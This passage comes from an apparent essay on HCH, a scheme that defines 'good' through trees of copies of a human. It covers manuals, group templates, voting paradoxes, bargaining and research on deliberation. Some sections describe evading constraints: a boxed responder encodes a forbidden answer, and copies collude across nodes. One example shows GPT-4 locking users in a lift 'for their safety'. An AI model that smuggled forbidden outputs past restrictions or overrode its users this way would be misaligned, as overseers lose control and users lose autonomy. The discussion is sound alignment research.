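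Copies also need a format for their messages. Dai once asked Christiano for plain-language instructions that would let a person do a copy's job. One sample Christiano gave was "List the most plausible meanings you can think of for the expression X", which he applied to the phrase "something you design for the present". His first meaning was, roughly, a thing that the listener regularly designs for use at the time of designing it. He wrote it in nested curly brackets, each pointing to a smaller message. Further instructions would explain this notation and describe what makes an answer good. The format is exact, but the reader must still judge which meanings are "plausible", such as whether "the present" is more likely to mean now or a gift. Similarly, if Hugh were instructed to list the most serious objections to burning the diaries, he would have to decide what is serious.

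The instructions need a rule for interpreting ambiguous wording. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) compare written principles for AI with statutes, which judges may read narrowly, according to their words, or broadly, according to their purpose. To illustrate, they gave the AI model GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. When a couple insisted on going down to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It eventually released them, reasoning that longer confinement might do more harm than good.

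Readers can also take instructions too literally. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had AI models judge whether chatbots followed OpenAI's published rule on preventing imminent harm. The rule recommends a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked down chatbots that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR might have saved a life.

Hugh will also need to know what to do when moral considerations conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) took lists of principles for choosing the better of two chatbot replies and applied each list in two ways. Either a language model read the whole list and chose, or each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods picked the same reply only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list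 of principles is "not yet an executable decision rule". If Hugh's manual lists honesty, kindness and loyalty without a way to combine them, he will have to decide how to do so himself.

The people who write the instructions can also be wrong. Dai asked what would happen if the whole field of linguistics were mistaken about some concept and everyone who followed it made the same mistake. Saunders agreed that running several versions of a question would not help, but thought the tree might recover if somebody reported that the final answer was wrong. Dai doubted that anyone could then find the part of an enormous tree that had caused the error. A customer can report a bad translation, but nobody can supply the correct answer to a moral question about promises. If the manual contained a mistaken moral theory, everyone who followed it would therefore share the mistake, and no outside report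 would correct it.

The authors must also decide whether Hugh should answer what is good or what the person asking would want. Answering what the person would want suits an assistant, but as a definition it makes "good" mean something different for each person who asks. Ines and the historian could ask the same question about the diaries and get opposite answers. If Hugh is instead told to answer what is good, and he knows that "good" means whatever his tree answers, he can reason that any answer he gives will be correct. The authors should therefore tell him to use the word in its ordinary sense and to forget, while he works, that anyone will use his answer as a definition.

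### The same question under two manuals

Suppose that Alice's team and a second team, led by Dora, write manuals that agree on everything except two rules.

| What the rule covers | Alice's manual | Dora's manual |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests and promises | Keep to the ordinary meaning of the words. | Work out what the person was trying to achieve. |
| Reasons on both sides | Follow the stronger reasons. | Unless one side is overwhelming, choose what people can still reverse. |

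Both sets of rules are reasonable. Alice's make Hugh easier to predict, and Dora's help to keep people in control.

Under Alice's manual, the words of the promise are clear, so the tree works as before and the top copy tells Ines to burn the diaries.

Under Dora's manual, the top copy also asks a copy why a dying man would want his wartime diaries burned unread. The copy replies that he probably wanted to spare his family and the men he wrote about. Sealing the diaries for seventy years would achieve most of that. It would also leave the decision open, whereas burning or reading the diaries can't be undone. Copies A1, A2, B and B1 return the same replies as before, but this time the top copy tells Ines to seal the diaries.

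Either of Dora's rules would have saved the diaries. If the promise is about sparing people, sealing the diaries keeps the promise and preserves the record, so the stronger reasons favour sealing. If the promise literally requires burning, the historian's modest interest is still a reason against it, and Hugh does not think the case for burning is overwhelming.

Now replace Hugh with Marta, who gives the historical record more weight.

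| Template | Alice's manual | Dora's manual |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh | Burn the diaries. | Seal them. |
| Marta | Give them to the historian. | Seal them. |

Alice's manual leaves this decision to the template. Dora's takes it away from both of them, although neither of her rules mentions diaries, historians or the dead. Her preference for reversible options has moral consequences in many other cases too, though her team might sincerely believe they had written only about procedure. For example, it favours continuing treatment when a dying patient asks to stop.

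### Rules against answering

In a 2022 paper about HCH, a philosophy student proposed a rulebook with some strict prohibitions. Copies would never run an unrestricted search through possible computations. They might reply that they could not safely answer questions about politics or decision theory (the study of rational choice, which includes how to respond to threats). These rules were meant to protect copies from arguments and threats that might change their goals. Collman and Wentworth had argued about whether anyone could list everything the humans need to do. The student thought the rulebook's writers could avoid that problem by ruling out large areas at once and accepting a less capable tree.

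Dai replied with the writer Jason Crawford's question of how moral and social progress could keep pace with science and industry. Such progress seemed "inescapably political" to Dai, so a tree with this rule couldn't help with it. The student accepted this, arguing that because people are hopelessly biased about politics, the tree should help design a better AI system, which could take up politics later. Dai also asked what people would do when a competitor or adversary confronted them with a problem in decision theory. The student found this more worrying and admitted they had no adequate answer.

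A definition of "good" can't postpone politics the way a research assistant sensibly can, because it has to cover political questions such as whether people may eat meat, whom a country should admit and what the rich owe the poor. If the tree declined to answer, a machine that relied on the definition would still have to do something. Leaving things as they are is also a choice, and it isn't a cautious one for the animals that would remain in factory farms.

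The authors also need a rule for what a copy should do when a copy below it refuses. Suppose that 1% of subquestions are political, independently of one another, and that a verdict needs 500 of them. If one refusal stops the whole answer, the chance of getting a verdict is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

If the copies higher in the tree continue without the missing reply, they will usually reach a verdict, but it will omit the considerations people disagree about most.

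A rule can restrict what someone answers, making it harder to stray from the task, without changing what that person wants. In Collman's example, a person asked for the capital of France answers "42" because only that output will save the world. If a new rule permitted only the names of cities, Collman expected the person to convey "42" through whatever communication the rule still allowed, perhaps by writing "Paris" 42 times. Collman compared this to keeping a powerful AI in a box, and thought this approach would become more worrying as the tree became more capable.

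Hugh could resist Dora's manual in a less dramatic way. The manual allows one exception, when the case for burning is overwhelming. If Hugh thinks Ines should keep her word exactly, a copy of him who answers a subquestion can describe the promise so movingly that the copies above find the case overwhelming. He could do this without being dishonest. As Collman pointed out, an AI system that learned from watching Hugh follow the rules might not follow them either if it met a stronger reason to break them than any in its training. This would not always be a fault, since people should sometimes override a fixed manual.

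Selectors have a good reason to show candidates the manual before choosing among them, because they can rely much more on a rule that Hugh thinks is right than on one he merely puts up with.

### How much does a text leave to its reader?

No experiment seems to have given one HCH manual to several templates. But AI developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, and researchers have asked different models to apply the same document. Disagreement between the models gives a rough idea of how much the verdicts might change if selectors kept the manual and replaced Hugh. It doesn't show how much copies of one Hugh would disagree, because they would tend to read the manual alike.

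Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three AI models OpenAI's full Model Spec, the company's rules for its chatbots, and had them judge whether 5,000 chatbot responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One model objected to 48% of the responses and the others to about 36%.

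One of these disagreements resembles the case of the diaries. A user wanted to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, to share with friends, and the chatbot declined out of respect for the testimony. One judge approved, citing a passage that lets the assistant push back when a request runs counter to the user's interests. Another objected, citing a passage that lets users transform material they provide. The document contains both passages, and the judges disagreed about which mattered more. Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to force such trade-offs, so models would presumably agree more often about everyday requests.

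Conflicts like this may be common even in ordinary material. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) discusses work by Buyl and colleagues, who sorted examples used to train AI models by whether the relevant principles agreed, conflicted or left the answer open. In a large share of the examples, the principles did not agree on an answer, so whoever applied them had to decide.

Vague rules leave the most to the reader. He and colleagues asked five AI models to judge real conversations by 56 rules adapted from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%. When the researchers told the models how to interpret five of the most disputed rules, for instance narrowly or broadly,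 disagreement generally fell. This supports giving Hugh a rule about ambiguity, but whoever writes his instructions would still have to choose the rule, and Alice and Dora chose differently.

Some disagreement about how to apply a principle has little to do with who is reading it. When Clifford and colleagues asked which of two replies a given principle favoured, different models agreed 73% of the time, but a single model agreed with itself only 81% of the time. Using a different model therefore added only about eight percentage points of disagreement to the 19 already there.

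Readers may also agree on which option is worse but differ about how strict to be. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, had AI judges from three companies score the same chatbot responses against published policies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. One chatbot's score varied by up to 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale depending on the judge, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. If people judge similarly, Hugh and Marta might agree that reading the diaries aloud on television would be worse than showing them to one historian, but disagree about whether showing them to the historian is wrong. A definition that asked the tree only to compare options might depend less on the template, though it would never establish that an option was acceptable.

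The length of a manual can change how people read each rule in it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six AI models whether 500 conversations broke any of 57 rules based on OpenAI's. The models judged each rule separately and then all the rules together. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the full set. The separate and combined verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

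Part of that increase may be simple arithmetic. If a model wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time when it judges a rule alone, then over 57 independent judgments it will report at least one with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 44%.

But Liao and colleagues also compared the rules one at a time, and the models' verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of them, almost always towards leniency. Alice's team therefore can't test each rule on Bob separately and assume that he will apply it as strictly when it is part of a long set of instructions. Forcing the models to go through every rule made some models more consistent and others less so, but rewriting the rules to state how they interact helped.

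More detailed texts can produce much more agreement. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime with long documents that include rulings on borderline cases. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Disagreement between AI models fell by a factor of up to 57. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model given a constitution to consult chose the intended answer to 98% of 240 multiple-choice questions. The constitution was meant to determine the answer to each of those questions, so the result doesn't show how often it would do so in real cases.

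People applied the long definitions less consistently than the models did. When judging whether a conversation showed intent to commit a nonviolent crime, three people who had the full text failed to agree in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three AI models. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep such a long text in mind, so they fall back on intuition. Hugh probably has longer to think than those readers did, but a manual detailed enough to replace his judgment may still be too long for him to apply.

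The agreement also depended on the team's own rulings. When Berlin and Swanda's sources conflicted, for instance over whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, the team debated the matter and wrote down a decision. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly recommends adding human decisions about particular cases, from many contexts and cultures, to AI constitutions. A manual with a thousand decided cases would guide Hugh far better than one that told him to be fair. But each decision would be a moral judgment by the manual's authors, so Hugh would be extending their values to new cases more than applying his own.

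Selectors could find out how far this has gone by extending the table with Hugh and Marta to many candidates, several manuals and a few hundred hard questions. They should take most care in choosing the template if replacing it changes the verdicts most, and in choosing Alice and Dora if replacing the manual changes them more.

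## Can a group take the place of the single human?

Hugh and Marta could also share the job. In his comments on the 2022 paper, Joe Collman wrote that H "almost certainly isn't one individual human" once people actually build HCH. He pictured a group of researchers with software and various ways to consult outsiders. More generally, H would be whatever process produces the answers that a model learns from, so the letter stands for "human process" more than for "human".

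The student who wrote the paper accepted this, and thought a research group with bylaws and good tools might resist dangerous texts better than one person. Collman still saw some value in starting with a single person, because anyone who imagines a group is tempted to dismiss problems too quickly by saying the group will solve them, without saying how. A group could be placed at several points in the recursion.

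### Four ways to put a group in the tree

Suppose the selectors want to use Hugh, Marta and Tomas, the candidate who gives promises the least weight. They could put all three in every node. Let G be the procedure by which the three produce one reply, including who speaks, how long they talk and how they settle disagreements. Then

HCH_G(Q) = G's answer to Q when G may put questions to HCH_G.

This is the original definition with G in place of H. Each copy is now a copy of the whole team, and the day of work at each node is a day-long team meeting.

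They could instead put different people at different nodes. Write r(Q) for the member whom some rule r picks to answer question Q. Then

Mix(Q) = r(Q)'s answer to Q when r(Q) may put questions to Mix.

The rule might send questions about archives to Marta, or it might assign each question at random, in which case the verdict on Ines's diaries could change between runs.

Another option is to give each member a separate tree and combine the final answers by some rule C:

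Comb(Q) = C(HCH_Hugh(Q), HCH_Marta(Q), HCH_Tomas(Q)).

In this design no copy of Hugh ever exchanges a message with a copy of Marta.

Finally, the selectors could record the three deliberating and train a model M on the recordings until M(Q) is close to what G would have answered. The model then replaces the people:

HCH_M(Q) = M's answer to Q when M may put questions to HCH_M.

| Design | Who answers the question about promises to the dead | Where the members settle their disagreements |
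|---|---|---|
| Team nodes | Hugh, Marta and Tomas together | Inside every node |
| Mixed nodes | Whichever of them the rule picks | Nowhere, unless a copy higher up notices one |
| Separate trees | Each of them, in their own tree | Once, after all the trees have finished |
| Imitated panel | A model trained on recordings of the three | Inside the model's prediction of their meeting |

With mixed nodes, the person who writes the rule r has a lot of power. If r sends Marta every question about how much something matters, the tree has Marta's values, however many nodes Hugh and Tomas occupy.

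### Voting on the parts or on the whole

The top copy in the original tree told Ines to burn the diaries because the promise still bound her and the historian's need was too small to release her. Suppose the three members judge those two claims as follows.

| | The promise still binds Ines | The historian's need is too small to release her | Both, so she should burn the diaries |
|---|---|---|---|
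| Hugh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marta | Yes | No | No |
| Tomas | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. But if they vote on each subquestion within one tree, the majority says yes to both, which means Ines has to burn the diaries. If they use separate trees and vote only on the final answer, they decide two to one that she doesn't have to.

Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. A majority can find that a contract was valid, and a majority that the defendant broke it, while a majority also finds that the defendant is not liable. In List and Pettit's starker example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that they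 can bear the loss of pay. Yet all three vote against buying it, because each rejects a different one of these reasons.

A team at the top of the tree would face this problem. Both replies from below are yes, but two of the three people reading them still think Ines needn't burn anything. The manual would have to specify whether they should trust the replies or their own judgment.

Such clashes need not be rare. If three members answer two independent questions at random, each of the four possible pairs of answers has probability 1/4, and the pattern in the table comes up with probability

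6 × (1/4)³ ≈ 9.4%.

As the group grows, this figure approaches 25%. People who mostly agree clash in this way less often. If each member accepts each claim 90% of the time, a group of three will do so about 4% of the time. But a large tree may combine claims thousands of times.

Voting on the parts does have an advantage when the questions have right answers. Suppose both claims are true, and each member independently judges each claim correctly 80% of the time. A majority of three gets a single claim right with probability 0.896, so it gets both right about 80% of the time. If the three vote only on the conclusion, each accepts it with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and the majority is right only about 70% of the time. When just one of the claims is true, voting on the conclusion is slightly better, at 93% compared with 91%. This is a reason to vote on subquestions about soldiers' diaries, but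 it helps little with promises to the dead, where nobody can say what being right 80% of the time would mean.

A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit consider any rule that turns the members' judgments on P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q" into judgments for the group. They ask the rule to do three things:

- accept any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are consistent and complete;
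- treat members alike, so that nothing changes if Hugh and Marta swap opinions;
- treat propositions alike, so that the group's view of each one depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for all of them.

They prove that no such rule can guarantee group judgments that are consistent, settle every question and include whatever follows from them. In a companion paper with the same main title, List and Pettit (2004) compare this result with older ones about combining preferences, including the best known, Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting.

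Using separate trees doesn't avoid this problem. Even if each tree is perfectly consistent, a machine that asks the combined trees the three questions one at a time will get the answers yes, yes and no, and its definition of "good" will contradict itself.

To avoid this, the group has to give something up. It can let one member decide, which brings back the single human, or it can require more than a bare majority. With k propositions to settle, the group's judgments will be consistent if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. Here k is 3, so all three members would have to agree, and they don't all agree on any of the propositions about the diaries.

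The group can also vote on reasons and derive its conclusions from them. This suits an HCH tree, whose copies already split questions into reasons. But people disagree about which claims are reasons and which are conclusions. Marta might be most sure that the diaries should survive, and conclude from this that the promise must bind less tightly than Hugh thinks. So whoever splits the question decides part of the answer before the group votes.

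The contradictions also disappear if the members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, those who say yes are on one side and those who say no are on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority view is then always the view of the person in the middle. On a scale of how much promises weigh, Hugh was at 7, Marta at 5 and Tomas at 3. If every question depended only on that scale, the selectors could drop Hugh and Tomas and get the same verdicts from Marta.

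### Combining whole trees

Ordinary voting also doesn't account for how much each member cares, so a majority with mild opinions can override a minority with strong ones. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI in 2023, raised this problem in a proposal for simulated panels and considered quadratic voting as one remedy. Each voter has a budget of credits and spends 1 for one vote on a question, 4 for two votes and 9 for three. A member can then win on the few questions that matter most to them. In real elections people might secretly trade votes, but Leike pointed out that this can be forbidden in a simulation.

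Bargaining takes strength of feeling into account more directly. Suppose Hugh's and Marta's trees rate each possible outcome from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Hugh's tree | Marta's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ines burns the diaries | 10 | 0 |
| She seals them for seventy years | 7 | 6 |
| She gives them to the historian | 1 | 10 |
| No agreement, so they stay in a drawer | 4 | 4 |

The standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, is to pick the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. Sealing the diaries gives

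(7 − 4) × (6 − 4) = 6,

and each of the other two outcomes leaves one side worse off than the drawer. So the trees agree on sealing, although neither of them thinks it best. The drawer does a lot of work here. If the historian would get the diaries whenever the trees failed to agree, Marta's tree would have nothing to gain from any deal, and the historian would get them.

In an online discussion of how an AI might serve everyone's values at once, one participant imagined bargaining as an idealized marketplace. Many people want to spread wild nature, perhaps to other planets, and a few care a great deal about the suffering of wild animals. The few could pay the many a price both groups thought fair for nature with less suffering.

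Bargaining is an attractive way to share out a future, but an odd way to find out what is good. If the trees bargain over many questions together, Hugh's tree might give way on the diaries in return for a concession about farm animals. Ines's answer would then depend on that deal. The deal might be a good one, but neither Hugh nor Marta would have told her that this is what she ought to do.

The moral parliament lies somewhere between voting and bargaining. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and does what the delegates decide after negotiating and voting. In one version, the side with the most votes always wins, but the delegates act as though each side's chance of winning equaled its share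 of the vote. If Hugh's tree had 60% of the seats and Marta's had 40%, Hugh's delegates would win every ordinary vote and could ignore Marta's. But if they think they have a 40% chance of losing, they have a reason to concede questions they care little about in exchange for support on the ones they care about most.

Leike distinguished his proposal from the related idea of a moral parliament. A parliament of theories assumes that the theories philosophers discuss can predict what matters to people when they answer questions of value, whereas he wanted to imitate how actual people approach such questions. Giving the seats to trees built on actual people would meet that objection, but these delegates would have had three million years to think about tactics. Any method that counts how much a delegate cares gives each one a reason to exaggerate, and Collman's point that an answer is also an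 action suggests that some would.

### Do shared aims matter more than different blind spots?

The main attraction of a group is that its members have different blind spots. In the earlier example with judges, using more copies of one person could never remove the half of their error that they shared. Hugh, Marta and Tomas share some errors too, but fewer.

Unlike copies of one person, the members of a mixed group don't all want the same things. When Collman defended HCH against Wentworth's comparison with bureaucracies, he relied partly on the fact that giant bureaucracies lack uniform values and have to spend resources correcting errors. In a mixed group, a copy of Hugh who receives a reply from Tomas has to work out how much of it reflects the evidence and how much reflects Tomas's own values, and he may ask several more copies to check.

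How serious this drawback is depends on why organizations fail, which Wei Dai and Wentworth disputed. Dai argued that everyone in real institutions has an incentive to claim more credit than they deserve, and that this must be a big part of the problem. Economists' explanations of waste in organizations nearly all assume that the participants have different interests. Dai thought most of the waste would vanish from their models if they assumed shared interests instead, and so questioned whether experience with ordinary institutions could show that HCH would have the same troubles.

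Wentworth answered that people in some institutions already come close to sharing the same aims. Most of the start-ups he had worked at had about 20 people who were not trying to game the system, yet they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought the harder problem was information. Producers learn from prices what other people need, which would be useful even if everybody had the same goal. He added that people hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, not out of selfishness, and that copies in a tree would do the same. Answers that left out the contrary evidence would look stronger and so be passed further up the tree.

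Another participant supported Wentworth with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents spent hours each week negotiating which outings to allow. They then replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and nearly all the negotiating stopped. The residents had trusted one another to be honest, but it was hard to know how much an outing was worth to someone else.

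Dai didn't deny this, but pointed out that a tree has unlimited free labour, so work that is only detailed and takes a lot of effort may not be a serious obstacle. Conflicting interests cause a different problem, because people who misstate their costs to get a better price will miss some trades that would have helped both sides. Dai was not very confident about this, and was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but wanted to know why shared aims and unlimited labour would still not be enough. Someone else suggested that 90% or even 99% of the copies could work on incentives, oversight and training. Wentworth replied that the copies would have to invent all of that themselves, which seemed about as hard as the alignment problem they were supposed to solve.

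In Ought's Relay project, a coding mistake passed from player to player even though all of them were volunteers who wanted the puzzle solved. This is some evidence for Wentworth's view, but the players were few and worked in a hurry, so Dai's question about unlimited labour remains open.

If Dai is right that shared aims remove much of what makes organizations fail, a tree that mixes Hugh with Marta gives up a great deal. But mixing them loses little if Wentworth is right, because a tree of Hughs would still fail in most of the same ways. Someone who is more pessimistic about HCH in general therefore has less reason to insist on a single template.

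The designs also differ in how much they suffer from conflicting values. Collman's version of H was a hand-picked team. In a tree of such nodes, every node holds the same team, so values are uniform from one node to the next, but members can still disagree within each node. That conflict could spread between nodes, because a member who drafts her team's reply knows that a copy of herself will read it. Over a few million nodes, her copies might start working together to promote her views.

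Separate trees keep the full benefit of shared aims until the final vote, but Marta can then outvote Hugh without ever having told him what he missed. A sensible compromise would be to have the copies in each tree finish a draft, show it to the other trees and then revise it. Hugh's copies could learn from Marta's draft that he had forgotten about the soldiers' grandchildren, and could still decide that the promise matters more. The drafts could also be used to persuade, so his copies would have to treat them as carefully as any other text from outside.

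### What happens when real groups deliberate

List and Pettit considered a gentler way out of their dilemma, in which members talk until their views are close enough that the majority judgments no longer conflict. They weren't sure that talking has this effect, and cited doubts raised by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups, each drawn from either a liberal city or a conservative one. After discussion, the liberal groups were more liberal, the conservative groups were more conservative, and members of the same group agreed with one another more. People who already agree can evidently move further in the same direction by talking, and this might also happen in a tree made entirely of Hughs.

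Better-organized discussions among mixed groups have had better results. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists what theorists ask of good deliberation, including relevant information, roughly equal chances to speak and be heard, and arguments that aim at the common good instead of advantage. A deliberative poll is meant to provide these conditions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue. The organizers survey a representative sample, give the participants balanced materials and time to discuss them, and survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), research on these polls has often found substantial changes in average opinion and gains in knowledge. Participants can also become less polarized on complex policy questions, though not on symbolic ones tied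 to people's identities.

The changes are not always large. America in One Room brought together 526 registered voters from across the United States in 2019. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports that participants' hostility to people in the opposing party fell by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell by 0.37 among Republicans and 0.07 among Democrats.

A 2017 poll in South Korea considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among participants who had chosen a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session of discussion, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026). The organizers did not release the later answers person by person, so individuals may have changed their minds in both directions.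 But if a team at one node behaved like this panel, three days of discussion would barely change its verdict.

What people say in these discussions matters as well as how long they talk. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites one study in which statements backed by reasons changed more opinions, and another, with 65 people in eight groups, in which sharing personal experiences had a significant effect. Voting aside, this is an argument for a team, because its members can describe experiences the others haven't had. Marta can tell the others what it was like to grow up in a family that never spoke about the war, whereas a million copies of Hugh would have only the same childhood to describe to each other.

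Language models can also help groups find words they agree on. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a model to write statements that people with different opinions would endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), a larger study from the same laboratory, DeepMind, describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a social or political question. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule to pick a winner. The members then criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

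Tessler and colleagues studied 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, while people who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

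This may be the most promising procedure so far for a team node, because it would let Hugh, Marta and Tomas send up one reply that all three had corrected. But the ratings measure how much people liked the statements, and people can agree on something false. The mediator would also become part of G. If it tended to play down a certain kind of objection, it would do so at every node, and the whole tree would have a blind spot that none of the three team members had to begin with.

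### Imitating a panel

*A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) suggests recording real panels and training a language model to continue their work. AI systems face millions of questions about values, and Leike estimated that a representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run. He presented the model as a much cheaper approximation that would not replace people in important decisions.

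The plan has four steps. Staff collect questions of value, starting with ones like how a chatbot should respond to a contested request. People from varied backgrounds deliberate about these questions, with AI assistants to explain the facts, and the developers record everything. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped their views. The developers then train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background. When a new question arrives, copies of the model, each given a different background, discuss it, and some rule combines their conclusions. Leike imagined a button next to each of ChatGPT's answers that would let any user object and start a simulated panel on whether the answer was appropriate.

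Leike acknowledged that most people would never take part and that nobody would be clearly to blame for a bad decision. He also thought it would be hard in the long term to make the simulated people better at deliberating without changing their values, since people's values tend to change as they become more educated. Hugh's training raised the same problem, except that here there is no trained Hugh to ask. Leike proposed waiting until real people had changed their minds and then recording them again. That suits a product that developers can update, but a definition of "good" fixed once would keep the values people held in the year they were recorded.

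In an online discussion of how AI should learn human values, one participant argued that a committee giving feedback to an AI would never need to meet. The committee is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems can predict the committee's feedback. A researcher at Google DeepMind asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without asking some people.

Jang and colleagues tested this using the South Korean poll. For each of six language models, they created 498 simulated participants and gave each one the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. These participants read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

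| Share in favour of resuming construction | Real panel | Six simulated panels |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After the information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, which the real panel had rejected. The debate had little to do with this result. When the simulated participants could see only their own earlier remarks, the final shares were within 9 percentage points of those after a debate. In another test, Jang and colleagues showed each participant an argument against its current position. Participants were less likely to change sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When it was attributed to their own previous turn, between 81% and 93% changed sides.

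A result from the same researchers' work with Korean opinion surveys is more worrying for anyone who wants a group for its diversity. They compared pairs of people of the same sex, age group, education and region. Two simulated people chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, while two real people did so only 4% to 8%. So the simulated panel had lost most of the variety within each demographic group.

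Wali and Tayyab ran a similar comparison with the voters from America in One Room, using somewhat older models. After reading balanced information, simulated voters based on GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile to the opposing party, while the real voters had become less hostile. Simulated voters based on three other models shifted in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and those based on another barely shifted. When the researchers replaced the information with encyclopedia articles about gardening, chess and the history of pasta, the simulated voters based on GPT-5.1 became 0.75 points less hostile. The researchers concluded that the policy material had caused the hostility, and that the model was relying on a stereotype of each voter instead of reasoning from the information. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the real voters had also met and talked.

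Neither experiment tested Leike's proposal in full. The researchers gave the models a few facts about each person, while Leike wanted to train a model on recordings and a page or two of each person's own account of their life. That training might well restore some of the missing variety. But he thought the best check on a simulated panel was to compare its decisions with those of real panels, and the simulated panels in South Korea failed that check.

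Developers have so far relied more on consulting real people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* notes that AI companies, including OpenAI in 2023, funded research on deliberation and on selecting panels by lot, but expresses doubt that these are a complete model of democracy. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and made some changes where the two disagreed. This is much closer to a poll than to the simulated panels Leike had in mind.

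Some philosophers would stop there on principle. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, partly because fair and open procedures for reconciling people's interests are valuable apart from the results they produce. If that is right, even a perfect imitation of Hugh, Marta and Tomas would lack something that actually meeting provides. So would a tree of team nodes, because its millions of meetings are also imaginary. The three would really meet only if the selectors brought them together before fixing the definition, and then they could at least refuse to take part.

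## Who has the right to choose the template?

Hugh, Marta and Tomas could refuse to let anyone copy them, but the people who would be bound by their verdicts have no such choice. Those people might complain that the selectors chose badly, perhaps because Hugh cares too much about promises. They might also complain that nobody gave the selectors the right to choose, which remains true even if Hugh judges superbly.

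Better evidence about Hugh's judgment would not show that he was legitimately chosen as the template, and a fair vote in his favour would not show that his judgment is good. If a spectator at a football match took the referee's whistle and got every decision right, the losing team could still ask who put the spectator in charge. A properly appointed referee, on the other hand, may still make bad decisions.

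Philosophers define "good" in articles without asking anyone's permission, but authorization becomes an issue when someone gives the definition to a machine with power over people who never accepted it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, see nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows its user's preferences, if it can significantly affect only that user. But they think a system that can shape humanity's whole future should not be "beholden to the preferential whims of any one person". Hugh's defenders can answer that a view reached after three million years of reflection is not a whim. That answer defends the quality of his judgment, and people could accept it and still object that they had no part in choosing him.

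### A few well-chosen people

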